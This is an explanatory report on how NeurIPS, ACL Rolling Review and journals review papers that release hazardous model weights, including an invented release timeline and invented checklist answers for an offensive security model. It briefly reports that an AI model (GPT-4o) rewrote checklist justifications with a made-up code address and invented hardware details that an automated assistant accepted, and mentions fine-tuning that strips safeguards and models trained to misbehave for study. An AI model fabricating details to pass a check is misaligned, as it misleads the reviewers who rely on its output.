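# Conference and journal ethics review of papers that release dangerous models

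## How a research model becomes public, and where peer review meets it

In peer review, conferences and journals ask outside researchers to judge a paper before an editor or committee decides whether to accept it. The system developed around text, but in machine learning, and increasingly in biology, the manuscript now often comes with a trained model. A few of these are hazardous models, meaning that their weights would give substantial help to someone intending serious harm. Conferences and journals have ethics procedures that can apply to such papers. How much the procedures can do depends partly on the order in which a laboratory trains its model, hands out copies, puts the files online and submits the paper.

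### Weights, checkpoints and copies

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the parameters a model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking permission, and can change it.

A checkpoint is a file of the model's weights, saved during or after training. Laboratories save many so that they can recover from crashes and study the intermediate states. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tracked the growth of bad behaviour by evaluating a checkpoint every 10 steps over runs of roughly 300 steps, or about thirty checkpoints per run. Their model had 32 billion weights. At the common two bytes per weight, a full checkpoint takes up about 64 gigabytes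 and fits on a cheap portable drive.

A copy of a checkpoint works exactly as well as the original, and the people who trained the model may never learn that it exists. A developer can withdraw a model that stays on its own servers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version sycophantic and liable to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not recall those copies. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but copies remain on other people's disks and on other sites. The developer can also publish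 a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

People also modify the models they download. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of new examples, can remove a model's safeguards or add harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues report that users have already fine-tuned thousands of openly available text models specifically to disable safeguards, and they expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Only one person needs to do this work and, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a single altered copy can then pass to many users who could not have made it themselves.

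Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, from no outside access, through queries over the internet, to full publication of weights, data and code. One intermediate option is a gated release, in which users must apply, identify themselves or accept terms before they get the model. If they can download it, though, everything above applies to the file once they do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that steps taken before release matter all the more because release cannot be reversed.

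### The models in question

Four kinds of research model come up repeatedly. Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones, which is useful for medicine but might also help someone working on a pathogen or a toxin. Models deliberately trained to misbehave, often called model organisms by analogy with laboratory animals, let researchers study how to detect or repair the fault. A third kind has had its safety training removed, so it answers requests that the original developer trained it to refuse. Offensive security agents are language models connected to software tools so that they can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Using one this way is a break-in unless the system's owner has given permission, in which case it is penetration testing, a normal security service.

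Most model organisms are not hazardous in the sense above. The five in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) include one that endorses users' bad arguments and one that stops partway through a task. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on one narrow bad task behaved worse. Some gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to half the time, including violent advice. Even so, they would give a person planning serious harm little that the original model did not already offer. The same comparison applies to a model without its safety training, whose danger depends mainly on how capable the original was.

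Biological design models are harder to safeguard because they cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), their safety must therefore depend mostly on controls outside the model, such as limits on access. Developers can also restrict the training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives) when training its DNA model Evo 2. In Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), a review of the model's first year, the developers report that this weakened the model's predictions on human viruses, as they intended.

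Much of the danger of an offensive agent can come from the software around the model, which a laboratory might publish without releasing any new weights.

### One model's year

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is among the largest machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS (2026) describes its procedure in a handbook. Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages, plus references, appendices and a checklist of questions about the work that they answer themselves. Reviewers, who are mostly fellow researchers, read and score it. An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends decisions, senior area chairs try to keep those decisions consistent, and program chairs run the whole process. Authors respond to the reviews in writing, the reviewers and the area chair discuss the responses, and the conference accepts or rejects the paper. During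 this process, a reviewer or area chair can raise an ethics flag to request a separate review of the paper on ethical grounds.

In an invented example, a university group builds a biological design model with seven billion weights, about 14 gigabytes per checkpoint, and submits a paper on it to NeurIPS 2026. The submission, discussion and decision dates below come from the NeurIPS (2026) calendar for authors. The reviewing period comes from the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track, which follows the same timeline as the main track. The laboratory's dates are made up but not unusual.

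| Date in 2026 | Step | Who has the weights | What reviewers have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January to 2 February | The group trains the model on the university's shared cluster | The group and the cluster's administrators | Nothing |
| 16 February | A student sends the final checkpoint to collaborators | Three institutions | Nothing |
| 4 and 6 May | The authors submit the abstract, then the anonymous paper | Three institutions | At most a title and abstract |
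| 11 May | The authors post a preprint under their own names | Three institutions | At most a title and abstract |
| 15 May | The authors upload the final checkpoint to a public hosting site | Anyone | At most a title and abstract |
| 29 May to 25 June | Reviewers read the paper and write their reviews | Anyone | First sight of the paper itself |
| 22 July | The authors receive the reviews | Anyone | The paper |
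| 27 July to 10 August | Discussion, with the authors taking part until 3 August | Anyone | The paper and the authors' replies |
| 24 September | NeurIPS announces its decisions | Anyone | The paper and the authors' replies |
| 6 November | The authors hand in the final version | Anyone | Their work is over |

Reviewers may see a title and abstract in May, when they bid on papers to review. By the first day any reviewer could read the full paper, the weights have been public for two weeks and the collaborators have had copies for more than three months. The decision comes 132 days after the upload.

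The group has broken no rule on timing. NeurIPS allows public preprints but tells reviewers not to look for them, because authors and reviewers are anonymous to each other. This makes it harder for reviewers to check whether a hazardous model's weights are already online, since searching for the model would probably reveal the authors' names. A reviewer who follows the rules may have to rely on the release plan in the paper, or ask.

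The submission system accepts supplementary material as a single archive of at most 100 megabytes, which reviewers may ignore. The invented checkpoint is about 140 times that size. Reviewers could access it only through an anonymous link, and few would have reason to, since their task is to judge the science. Authors may not upload any files during the response period, including a revised paper. If a reviewer objects to the release in July, the authors can offer only a written promise, which they might carry out at once on the hosting site or put into the final version in November.

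A more cautious group could reverse the order by posting the preprint in May and holding the weights until after 24 September. Reviewers and ethics reviewers would then have four months in which their comments might affect the release, although the copies that went out in February would still exist.

### Journals take longer

At a journal, an editor decides whether a manuscript is worth reviewing and, if so, sends it to a few referees. The authors revise the paper in response to the referees' reports, and the referees may review it again. This can take several rounds before the editor accepts or rejects the paper. There is usually no annual deadline and no fixed date for a decision. *Nature* received the paper by Betley and colleagues on 18 April 2025, accepted it seven months later, on 19 November, and published it on 14 January 2026. NeurIPS takes four and a half months from submission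 to decision.

More rounds of review give editors more chances to ask for changes, including changes to a model's release, but how much those chances matter depends on whether the authors have already released it. In the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison contrasts two routes. Developers on the traditional route typically release a model when the journal publishes the final paper. On the newer route, built around preprints, they may release it at any stage and on almost any platform. Some skip both routes and post the model on their own website, and Gitter says they have "completely sidestepped this entire process".

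Evo 2 took the newer route of release before journal review was complete. The Arc Institute released the preprint and the model in February 2025, and *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) appeared on *Nature*'s website on 4 March 2026. On publication day the Arc Institute counted over 88,000 downloads from the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 100,000 from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Those figures surely include repeat and automated downloads, so the number of people is smaller, but a great many copies were still in circulation before the journal finished its review. The early release also had a benefit, since feedback from researchers around the world helped the developers refine the tool during that year, according to an editor's note of March 2026 in Stanford University's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone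 in biology* (2025).

Conference and journal review overlap a little. Some journals in machine learning and statistics accept papers on a rolling schedule, and NeurIPS (2026) has included 88 of their papers in this year's programme. The journals' reviewers assessed those papers, so NeurIPS reviewers have not always seen the work presented at the conference.

### Three questions to keep apart

Discussions of "responsible publication" tend to treat the following questions as one, but a conference or journal can have a thorough answer to one of them and none to the others.

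Peer review exists to assess the content of a paper, including the method, the data, the results and any examples of harmful output. Reviewers have this evidence in front of them and can ask for a passage to be removed or a warning to be added.

Authors can release a model's weights to everyone while saying little about their method, or describe the method in detail and keep the weights private. The company EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its protein model ESM-3 before publishing it. The exclusion weakened some abilities that vaccine researchers wanted. Nick Sofroniew, who represented the company at the National Academies workshop, also listed milder and stricter options for other cases, including gated access, release only to vetted partners, and release in stages. Reviewers can have views on such choices, but they depend largely on the authors'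 account of them.

On the invented group's cluster, the security of the files before and after release depends on who can read the project folder, whether backups exist, what happens to the account of a student who leaves, and whether the collaborators ever deleted their copies. If a laboratory adds safeguards at the end of training, the intermediate checkpoints don't have them, so the laboratory can restrict access to the released model while leaving a more dangerous file in a folder that half the department can open.

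Evidence on this last question comes mostly from companies. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they doubted that current security would stop sophisticated attackers. This is only modest reassurance for universities, because companies have security staff and commercial reasons to guard their models, while a research group usually relies on whatever its computing centre provides. A thief who copies a checkpoint also leaves the original in place, so the group may never notice.

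## What NeurIPS asks authors about releasing risky models

NeurIPS learns about a model's release mainly from the paper's authors, who complete a checklist of sixteen questions and submit it in the same file as the paper. Five of the questions are relevant to models, covering the conference's Code of Ethics, the effects of the work on society, safeguards for risky releases, other people's licences, and the documentation of anything new that the authors publish. None of the questions covers where the authors keep the weights. The checklist grew out of an effort to make researchers think about the social effects of their work, and its questions still reflect that aim.

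### From broader impacts to a checklist

In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht and eleven co-authors (2018) proposed that peer reviewers in computer science should expect papers to discuss the negative consequences of the research for society as well as the positive ones. They published the proposal on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and hoped it would also encourage research and policy that reduce the harms of computing.

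In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and future consequences for society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them. The consequences of a poor statement were less clear. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that NeurIPS told authors on one page that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and warned on another that it could reject submissions on ethical grounds. The two rules are compatible, since one concerns the statement and the other the research, but authors had some reason to be confused.

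The requirement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the program chairs of the next conference, explained why they dropped it in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. They had concluded from a survey of authors, a workshop and talks with researchers that people wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The chairs replaced the statement with a checklist that also included the reproducibility questions NeurIPS had been asking since 2019. They put the checklist in the paper template so that authors would see the questions early, and they wanted it to be as little of a burden as possible.

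Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, though authors did not have to use the extra page to discuss harms.

In 2023 the conference added a Code of Ethics, and authors now state in the checklist whether their research conforms to it.

### What authors wrote when NeurIPS asked them

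The 2020 statements are the largest body of evidence on how machine-learning researchers respond to a compulsory question about harm. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected them from all 1,898 papers in that year's proceedings. The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse in detail. About 10% of papers effectively opted out; the share was 25% in theory and 2% in applications. Statements in the twelve computational biology papers averaged 255 words.

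Ashurst and colleagues also counted words with positive and negative meanings. On average, each statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call the method a crude proxy. For example, an author who writes that a model could help hospitals may use no word on the positive list.

The length and tone of a statement are weak evidence of how much thought went into it. Slightly more direct evidence comes from a small survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the 2020 conference. Ashurst and colleagues report that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one hour.

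Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and grouped the contents by theme. The most common type of impact was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). A much smaller theme is more relevant to releasing models. In 17 statements, authors wrote about making a technology available to more people, nearly always as a benefit. One exception was a paper on image generation, whose authors noted that easier access would also lower the barrier to misuse.

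About a fifth of the statements made recommendations on safe and effective use, such as checking a model's assumptions, developing ways to detect misuse, or regulating deepfakes. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not list withholding a model from particular users among their categories of recommendation, although individual statements may have mentioned it. Some authors argued that their method added little to what anyone could already do. That can be a good argument, but it requires a comparison with existing tools, which short statements rarely include.

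Nanayakkara and colleagues also think most authors wrote their statements near the end of a project, because the statements described impacts in retrospect. At that stage, a group can still choose a gated release. But to exclude dangerous material from the training data, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2, it would have to train the model again.

When the separate statement became optional in 2021, most authors stopped writing one. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found some discussion of societal impact in 768 papers, or 32.9% of the proceedings. They searched for set phrases such as "societal impact", so they may have missed some discussions, but a check of a dozen papers without those phrases found none.

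Liu and colleagues then analysed 231 of the discussions in detail. Authors mentioned malicious users in 33 (14%), proposed a way to reduce a harm in 26 (11%), and had carried one out in 5 (2.2%). The example given of a measure already carried out is a more efficient algorithm, meant to reduce the environmental impact of training. Many authors treated misuse as outside their control, or left it to practitioners, their subfield or future research. This is often fair for an algorithm in a published paper, but authors who release a model have more control because they decide who can download it, at least at first.

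All of these papers predate ChatGPT. Researchers have since heard much more debate about open weights, so the percentages are a better record of that period than an estimate for 2026.

### The 2026 checklist

Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question on the checklist and can add a justification of a sentence or two. Reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers all see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final version with the paper. If authors leave the checklist out, NeurIPS rejects the paper without review.

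The table paraphrases the five relevant items, combining the guidelines NeurIPS published for 2026 with the form itself. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) filled in the form at the end of *ReviewGuard*, a paper on automated peer review.

| Item | What the authors state | Meaning of "not applicable" | Guidance relevant to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Code of Ethics | Whether the research conforms to the Code in every respect | The authors have not read the Code | Authors who answer "no" should explain their special circumstances |
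| 10. Broader impacts | Whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society | The work has no effect on society | Authors should point out any direct path to harmful uses, and could discuss remedies such as gated release |
| 11. Safeguards | Whether the paper describes safeguards put in place for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse | The paper poses no such risks | Possible safeguards include usage rules, restrictions on access and safety filters |
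| 12. Existing assets | Whether the authors credit the owners of code, data and models and respect their licences | The paper uses no existing assets | Authors should give the version and licence of each |
| 13. New assets | Whether the authors document what they release | The paper releases nothing new | A structured template should cover training, licence and limitations |

For item 10, NeurIPS uses deepfakes to illustrate a direct path to misuse. A paper that improves image or video generators might point out that people could use its method to make deepfakes. A paper on a general method for training neural networks faster need not mention that it would speed up deepfake models too. By this standard, a paper that presents a biological design model or an offensive security agent should clearly discuss misuse.

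Item 11 is the most relevant to hazardous models. It covers models with a high risk of misuse or dual use, meaning that they can be used for both good and harm. Its examples include pretrained language models and image generators, which taken literally would cover a large share of the models in the field. It sets no threshold or test, so authors decide for themselves whether their model counts. NeurIPS also acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult and encourages authors to "make a best faith effort".

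For item 11, NeurIPS asks in the guidelines whether the authors have safeguards in place, and on the form whether the paper describes the safeguards they have put in place. Under either wording, authors cannot justify a "yes" with access controls they have only planned, but reviewers see only the description and may be unable to tell whether the controls exist.

*ReviewGuard* is an ordinary example of how authors use this freedom. Rasool and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to predict which papers will attract citations. They marked item 11 "not applicable", explaining that the models they release are research assistants for peer review without high-risk uses. That seems right. Some of their other answers are less precise. Under item 9 they report no negative effects on society, but under item 10 they name two: authors could game the system by inflating citations,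 and editors could rely too heavily on automated scores. Under item 13 they describe a new dataset but leave out the models. None of this matters much for a tool that scores papers, but researchers releasing a hazardous model fill in the same form.

NeurIPS says that answering "no" or "not applicable" is generally not a reason to reject a paper. It asks for a proper justification for a "no", although it calls justifications optional in another paragraph of the guidelines. In its handbook, NeurIPS tells reviewers the same thing and asks them to reward authors who are open about possible harms.

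Reviewers say on their form whether the authors have dealt adequately with negative effects on society. They also give an overall score from 1 to 6, and NeurIPS describes papers that deserve a 5 or 6 as having no unaddressed ethical considerations. A reviewer who notices a problem with the release plan and thinks it serious can therefore lower the score or raise an ethics flag, whatever the authors ticked.

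Items 4 and 5 encourage release. Item 4 requires every submission to provide a reasonable way to reproduce or verify its results. For a new model, this means giving access to it or a way to rebuild it. Access can be limited, for instance to registered users. Authors who withhold a hazardous model entirely must explain how to rebuild it, which might let a capable reader make much the same model. Item 5 covers open code and data, and NeurIPS accepts "no" as an answer, for example because the code is proprietary. NeurIPS warns authors who ran experiments that reviewers will view a "no" on item 4 unfavorably, but it gives no such warning for item 11.

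### Data storage and model release in the Code of Ethics

Authors who answer "yes" to item 9 commit themselves to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, a longer document. The Code first covers harm done during research, mostly to people who take part in studies or appear in datasets, then harm to society from the results, and finally measures to reduce that harm.

NeurIPS prohibits a few things outright. It does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. The first rule depends on the purpose of the research, so a model built to design medicines would not violate it, even if its weights would be very useful to someone making a toxin. Authors only have to consider or communicate most other risks.

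One clause, among the measures at the end, covers secure storage. Authors should use privacy protocols, encryption and anonymisation to reduce the risk of "data leakage or theft", with stronger measures for sensitive data such as biometric or medical records. The clause seems to be about datasets rather than model checkpoints, though a checkpoint is arguably data too. Its heading mentions only data, while the headings of the clauses on documentation and licences include "data and model". Anonymisation also makes little sense for a checkpoint, and the examples of sensitive data are about people. Encryption would protect a checkpoint, but a group could follow the clause fully for its dataset and leave its weights unencrypted on a shared drive.

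In a clause specific to models, NeurIPS asks authors to release high-risk models with the safeguards needed "to allow for controlled use", for example by requiring users to accept a code of conduct first. The clause is written as if the authors will release the model, and gives no guidance on when they should keep it private. A code of conduct is also a weak safeguard, because a person planning serious harm can agree to it as easily as anyone else. Stricter controls, such as checking who applicants are, would also satisfy the clause, but NeurIPS leaves that choice to the authors.

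Under another clause, authors who release artifacts (anything a paper produces besides its text) should make accessible whatever outsiders need to understand and audit them. The clause lists weights as an example. Such access is sensible for most research, since outside scrutiny finds errors and hidden faults. For a hazardous model, the two clauses can conflict, and NeurIPS does not rank them.

NeurIPS can reject work that violates the Code, and it lists loss of publication status among the possible penalties. These penalties apply to authors and papers, but they would not recover copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

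The rest of the checklist does not fill the gap on storage, though Item 8 comes closest. Authors describe the computers they used, including whether they ran the work on an internal cluster or with a cloud provider, and how much memory and storage it took, so that others can repeat the experiments. They can do this without mentioning who has access to the stored files. Item 8 also covers computing time spent on preliminary or failed runs that the paper leaves out. Such runs often produce checkpoints, but NeurIPS does not ask what happened to them.

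Items 11 and 13 apply to what authors release. If the biology group in the invented example had shared its checkpoint with collaborators and then decided against a public release, it could have marked item 13 "not applicable" and described its decision under item 11 as a safeguard. Both answers would have been honest, even though three institutions held copies, each with whatever security it had.

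NeurIPS handles experiments on people differently, by relying on local review. In item 15 of its checklist, authors say whether an institutional review board, a committee that approves research on human subjects, has approved the study, so NeurIPS does not have to inspect the study itself. It could ask a similar question about the storage of hazardous weights, but few universities are likely to have a committee that reviews this.

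### The same form filled in twice

Suppose a group takes an openly available language model with eight billion weights and fine-tunes it to find and exploit flaws in web servers. The new model breaks into test servers that the original could not. The group submits a paper and plans to release the weights. The table gives two invented sets of answers to items 10 to 13 and the release plan each implies.

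| Item | Careless authors | Careful authors |
|---|---|---|
| 10. Broader impacts | Yes. Like any security tool, the model has good uses and bad ones (Section 7). | Yes. Section 7 compares the model with the original on 40 test servers, describes which attackers would gain most, and weighs this against the benefit to people who test their own systems. |
| 11. Safeguards | No. Users can strip the safeguards from any model they download, so we release the weights without any. | Yes. Security teams must identify themselves and accept terms before they get the weights. We withhold the attack examples from the training data. Appendix D lists every remaining copy of the weights and the number of people with access. |
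| 12. Existing assets | Yes. We cite the original model and name its licence. | Yes. We give the version and licence of the original model and of each dataset, and explain which restrictions carry over to our model. |
| 13. New assets | Yes. A text file lists the training settings and the licence. | Yes. A structured description covers the training data, settings, licence, test results, known failures and prohibited uses. |

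Both sets of answers are admissible because every question is answered and the one "no" comes with a reason. The work of Casper and colleagues suggests that this reason is partly right, but it doesn't count against a gated release, which limits who gets the file in the first place.

The careless authors have more trouble with item 9, because the Code tells them to release high-risk models with safeguards. They could also answer "no" here and explain, or answer "yes" and treat the Code's "should" as advice. They could also mark item 11 "not applicable" and call the model a research prototype. That answer would be wrong under the form's definition, since the model clearly carries a risk of misuse, but someone would have to notice and object.

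A good reviewer would probably prefer the careful answers and might flag the careless ones. Even so, the authors volunteered the most useful sentence in the right-hand column, the one about Appendix D, and their answer to item 11 would be complete without it.

They would also have had to write the appendix carefully. Submissions are anonymous, so it could not name the university or its cluster. NeurIPS publishes accepted papers and their checklists, so a detailed account of where the weights are stored would be available to anyone who wanted to steal them. A confidential form would suit this information better, if someone with the right expertise read it.

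### Checking the answers

In 2024 NeurIPS tested whether an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 could help authors get their checklists right. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. For each question, the model received the author's answer and justification along with the text of the paper, and returned comments and a score. Use was voluntary, and only the authors saw the results. The assistant processed 234 submissions, including repeat versions of some papers.

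Most answers were "yes", but a significant share of authors chose "not applicable" on several questions, including those on impacts, safeguards and documentation. That answer was surely correct in many cases, because most papers do not release a high-risk model.

The assistant marked 8 to 13 of the 15 answers on every checklist as needing improvement, despite instructions to use the lowest score sparingly. Of the 52 authors who described problems with it, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. Even so, about 70% of authors who answered the surveys both before and after using it found it useful.

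Authors submitted the same paper a second time in 40 cases, and in 22 of these they had changed at least one answer. The most common change, made in five cases, was from "not applicable" to "yes" on documentation. Three authors made the same change on broader impacts. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as the originals. Longer answers may reflect better papers or only more effort on the form, and Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the assistant caused the changes.

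They also tried to fool the assistant by having another model, GPT-4o, improve the justifications in the 234 checklists without changing the papers. After three rounds, scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewritten justifications included a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a made-up web address for the code, and the assistant accepted both. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that the assistant could be useful to authors but might be a poor substitute for human review.

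When Goldberg and colleagues ran the assistant several times on the same paper, its scores for item 9, on the Code of Ethics, varied about as much as they did between different papers. Repeated scores were more consistent on every other question. A single score on item 9 was therefore weak evidence of whether the research complied with the Code.

The models of 2026 are far better than GPT-4 and would probably catch more contradictions between a checklist and its paper. The 2024 assistant could not process figures or follow links, so it could not check whether a promised access form existed. A newer system with internet access could visit the download page, and so could a reviewer if the authors supplied an anonymous link. But neither could inspect a folder on a university cluster or a copy on a collaborator's laptop. Checking those would require access to the machines, or at least a signed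 statement from the people who run them.

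## What the ACL Responsible NLP checklist asks about models

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Authors who submit papers to these conferences complete the Responsible NLP checklist, which has eighteen questions. Four cover the risks, licences, intended use and documentation of models that authors release. The checklist has no equivalent of item 11 on the NeurIPS checklist, which covers safeguards for risky releases, and authors can complete it without saying who holds the model's weights.

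### Origin and place in the submission

To publish at an ACL conference, authors first send their paper to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing service. Once they have the reviews, they can commit the paper to a particular conference, whose program chairs accept or reject it.

Until late 2021, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) pointed authors to separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility. Its *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced a single replacement. The program chairs of NAACL 2022, the conference of the ACL's North American chapter, developed it with the reproducibility specialist Jesse Dodge and others. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* explains that chairs of earlier conferences had wanted reviewers to flag ethical issues earlier and more consistently, and that the new form was meant as a first step in educating authors and reviewers.

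The chairs based the form largely on three existing checklists: the NeurIPS checklist of 2021, a reproducibility checklist by Dodge and colleagues, and a checklist on data that Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) had proposed in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*

Authors now answer the questions in ARR's submission form; before February 2024 they attached a separate PDF. They tick "yes", "no" or "not applicable". If they tick "yes", they name the section of the paper that contains the information. If they tick "no", they explain why it is missing or supply it in the form. Reviewers see the answers and treat them as one factor in their evaluation. Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki (2023), in *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies*, told reviewers to use the form as a kind of FAQ and to check it before complaining that a licence or a payment rate was missing.

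### The questions nearest to a released model

In A2, the broadest question, authors state whether they discussed any potential risks of their work. In its guidance on this question, ACL Rolling Review lists malicious uses, security and dual use among the things to consider, and suggests that authors explain how they could safeguard a system against misuse. It also suggests that they consider citing previous work on ways to reduce risk, such as gated release. An author could follow that last suggestion by citing a paper on gated release and still make the model's weights available to everyone.

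B2 is about licences and terms of distribution. Authors who release a model should put its licence, copyright information and terms of use in the package.

Under B3, authors state whether they used existing artifacts as the creators intended. For any artifacts they create, they state whether they specify an intended use and whether that use is compatible with the conditions under which they obtained the original material.

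ARR's guidance on B3 adds that the paper should describe efforts to limit the use of data and models to circumstances in which they are safe. This is the passage in the guidance most relevant to hazardous models. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins gave this point its own checkbox in their 2021 proposal, but ARR put it in the guidance, where authors can overlook it and still answer B3 in full. Both versions give the same example of such an effort, a data or model statement, which is a document that accompanies the files but does not control who downloads them.

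B5 covers the documentation of artifacts, such as which languages, subject areas and groups of people they represent. ARR links to documentation templates, including the model cards used on Hugging Face. The examples in the question suit a dataset better than a model, and they don't include a model's dangerous abilities.

Under C1, authors report the size of their models, the computing infrastructure and the total computing budget, including compute for experiments left out of the paper. Neither C1 nor the similar NeurIPS item requires them to mention checkpoints from those experiments.

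### Storage means personal data

The word "storage" appears once in ARR's guidance, under B4, which covers offensive content and information that identifies individuals. Authors who use personal data should specify the standards they applied to its storage and processing.

The wording comes from Rogers, Baldwin and Leins, who drew on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It requires organisations to protect personal data against unauthorised processing and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than they need to. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins divided authors' duties into three areas and wrote a checklist for only one, responsible data use. The other two were reproducibility, which included trained models as something for authors to distribute, and broader impacts, which included the danger that somebody might weaponise the research. The rule on storage is therefore in a list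 about data, most of it about people.

They advised researchers to consider how a bad actor could use the results before starting a project, and warned that even the instructions given to annotators may sometimes be unsafe to release.

B4 could still cover some models. Language models memorise parts of their training text, so a checkpoint trained on patients' letters arguably contains personal data, and its authors would have reason to describe how they store it. But a checkpoint trained to break into servers may contain no personal data. ACL's *Researchers*, a short version of the checklist for people planning a project, again advises anonymising data to protect privacy and gives no advice on looking after a model's files.

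### B3 applied to one model

The invented security group from the previous section, which fine-tuned a language model to break into web servers, could submit its paper to ARR instead of NeurIPS. Suppose that the original model's licence lets anyone download, modify and share it, on condition that neither the model nor anything built from it goes to commercial use. The group plans to publish its own weights under a licence that permits any use at all. A conscientious author would work through B3 like this:

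1. The author checks the group's own use of the original model against its licence. The work is academic research, so there is no conflict.
2. The author states an intended use for the new model, which is to test servers with the owner's permission.
3. The author compares the two licences and finds a problem. A company could take the new weights and sell a product based on them, which the original developer has forbidden.
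4. The group switches to the original non-commercial licence. The author answers "yes" and cites the section that explains the terms.

The conflict in step 3 resembles a loophole that Rogers, Baldwin and Leins wanted to close, in which researchers obtain data on research terms and then publish it, or models derived from it, under a licence that allows commercial use. Here B3 has prevented a breach of the licence. However, just as many people can download the same weights, and a non-commercial clause will not deter someone planning to break into a hospital's servers.

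If the original model had had a fully permissive licence, the group would have had nothing to correct. A harmless derivative, such as a model that sorts server logs, would have the same problem at step 3 as the dangerous one. A reviewer who notices the difference in risk can still raise it under A2 or flag the paper for ethics review.

### What a "no" costs

ARR phrases the questions to check transparency, in the form "Did you include [information]?" It prefers a "yes" but accepts a "no" with a proper justification, such as being unable to find a dataset's licence. A "no" is not grounds for rejection. In a policy statement, ACL (2023) explained that every question was meant to make authors reflect and to establish norms in the field, and that the chairs did not intend automatic rejections.

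A good argument for this is that laws, institutions and ideas of fair pay differ between countries, and the 2023 reviewer guide points out that no single rule would cover them all. Authors justify what they did, and reviewers decide whether they are convinced. But this approach also makes an honest account of a bad decision a satisfactory answer. If the security group writes that its model would help intruders and that it is releasing the weights to everyone, it can truthfully answer "yes" to A2.

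The penalties are mostly for filling in the form badly. ARR rejects a submission without review, known as a desk rejection, if the authors systematically fail to point to sections or give justifications for the questions relevant to their research. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to desk rejection. Separately, ARR reserves the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, including when the authors have not adequately addressed legitimate concerns.

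ARR is stricter about limitations than about risks. It desk-rejects any paper without a section titled "Limitations". An ethics section is optional and does not count towards the page limit if it comes at the end.

ARR's anonymity rules could make a gated release harder to review because they ban links to file-hosting services that can track downloads. The ban would probably cover a gate that records who applies, so authors would have to describe the gate to reviewers without letting them try it.

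### Publishing the answers

For most of the checklist's history, only the people handling a submission saw the answers. The chairs of the 2023 ACL conference published them as appendices to accepted papers and compared them to the reporting summaries in *Nature*, but the practice then lapsed. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) brought it back for EMNLP, a large annual conference on empirical methods in NLP, and for the ACL conferences after it. ACL Rolling Review hoped that authors would think more carefully knowing that anyone could read their answers.

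The questions stayed the same, but outsiders can now compare a published answer with the paper and, for a model, with the licence and files on the download page. They can do this only after a paper is accepted.

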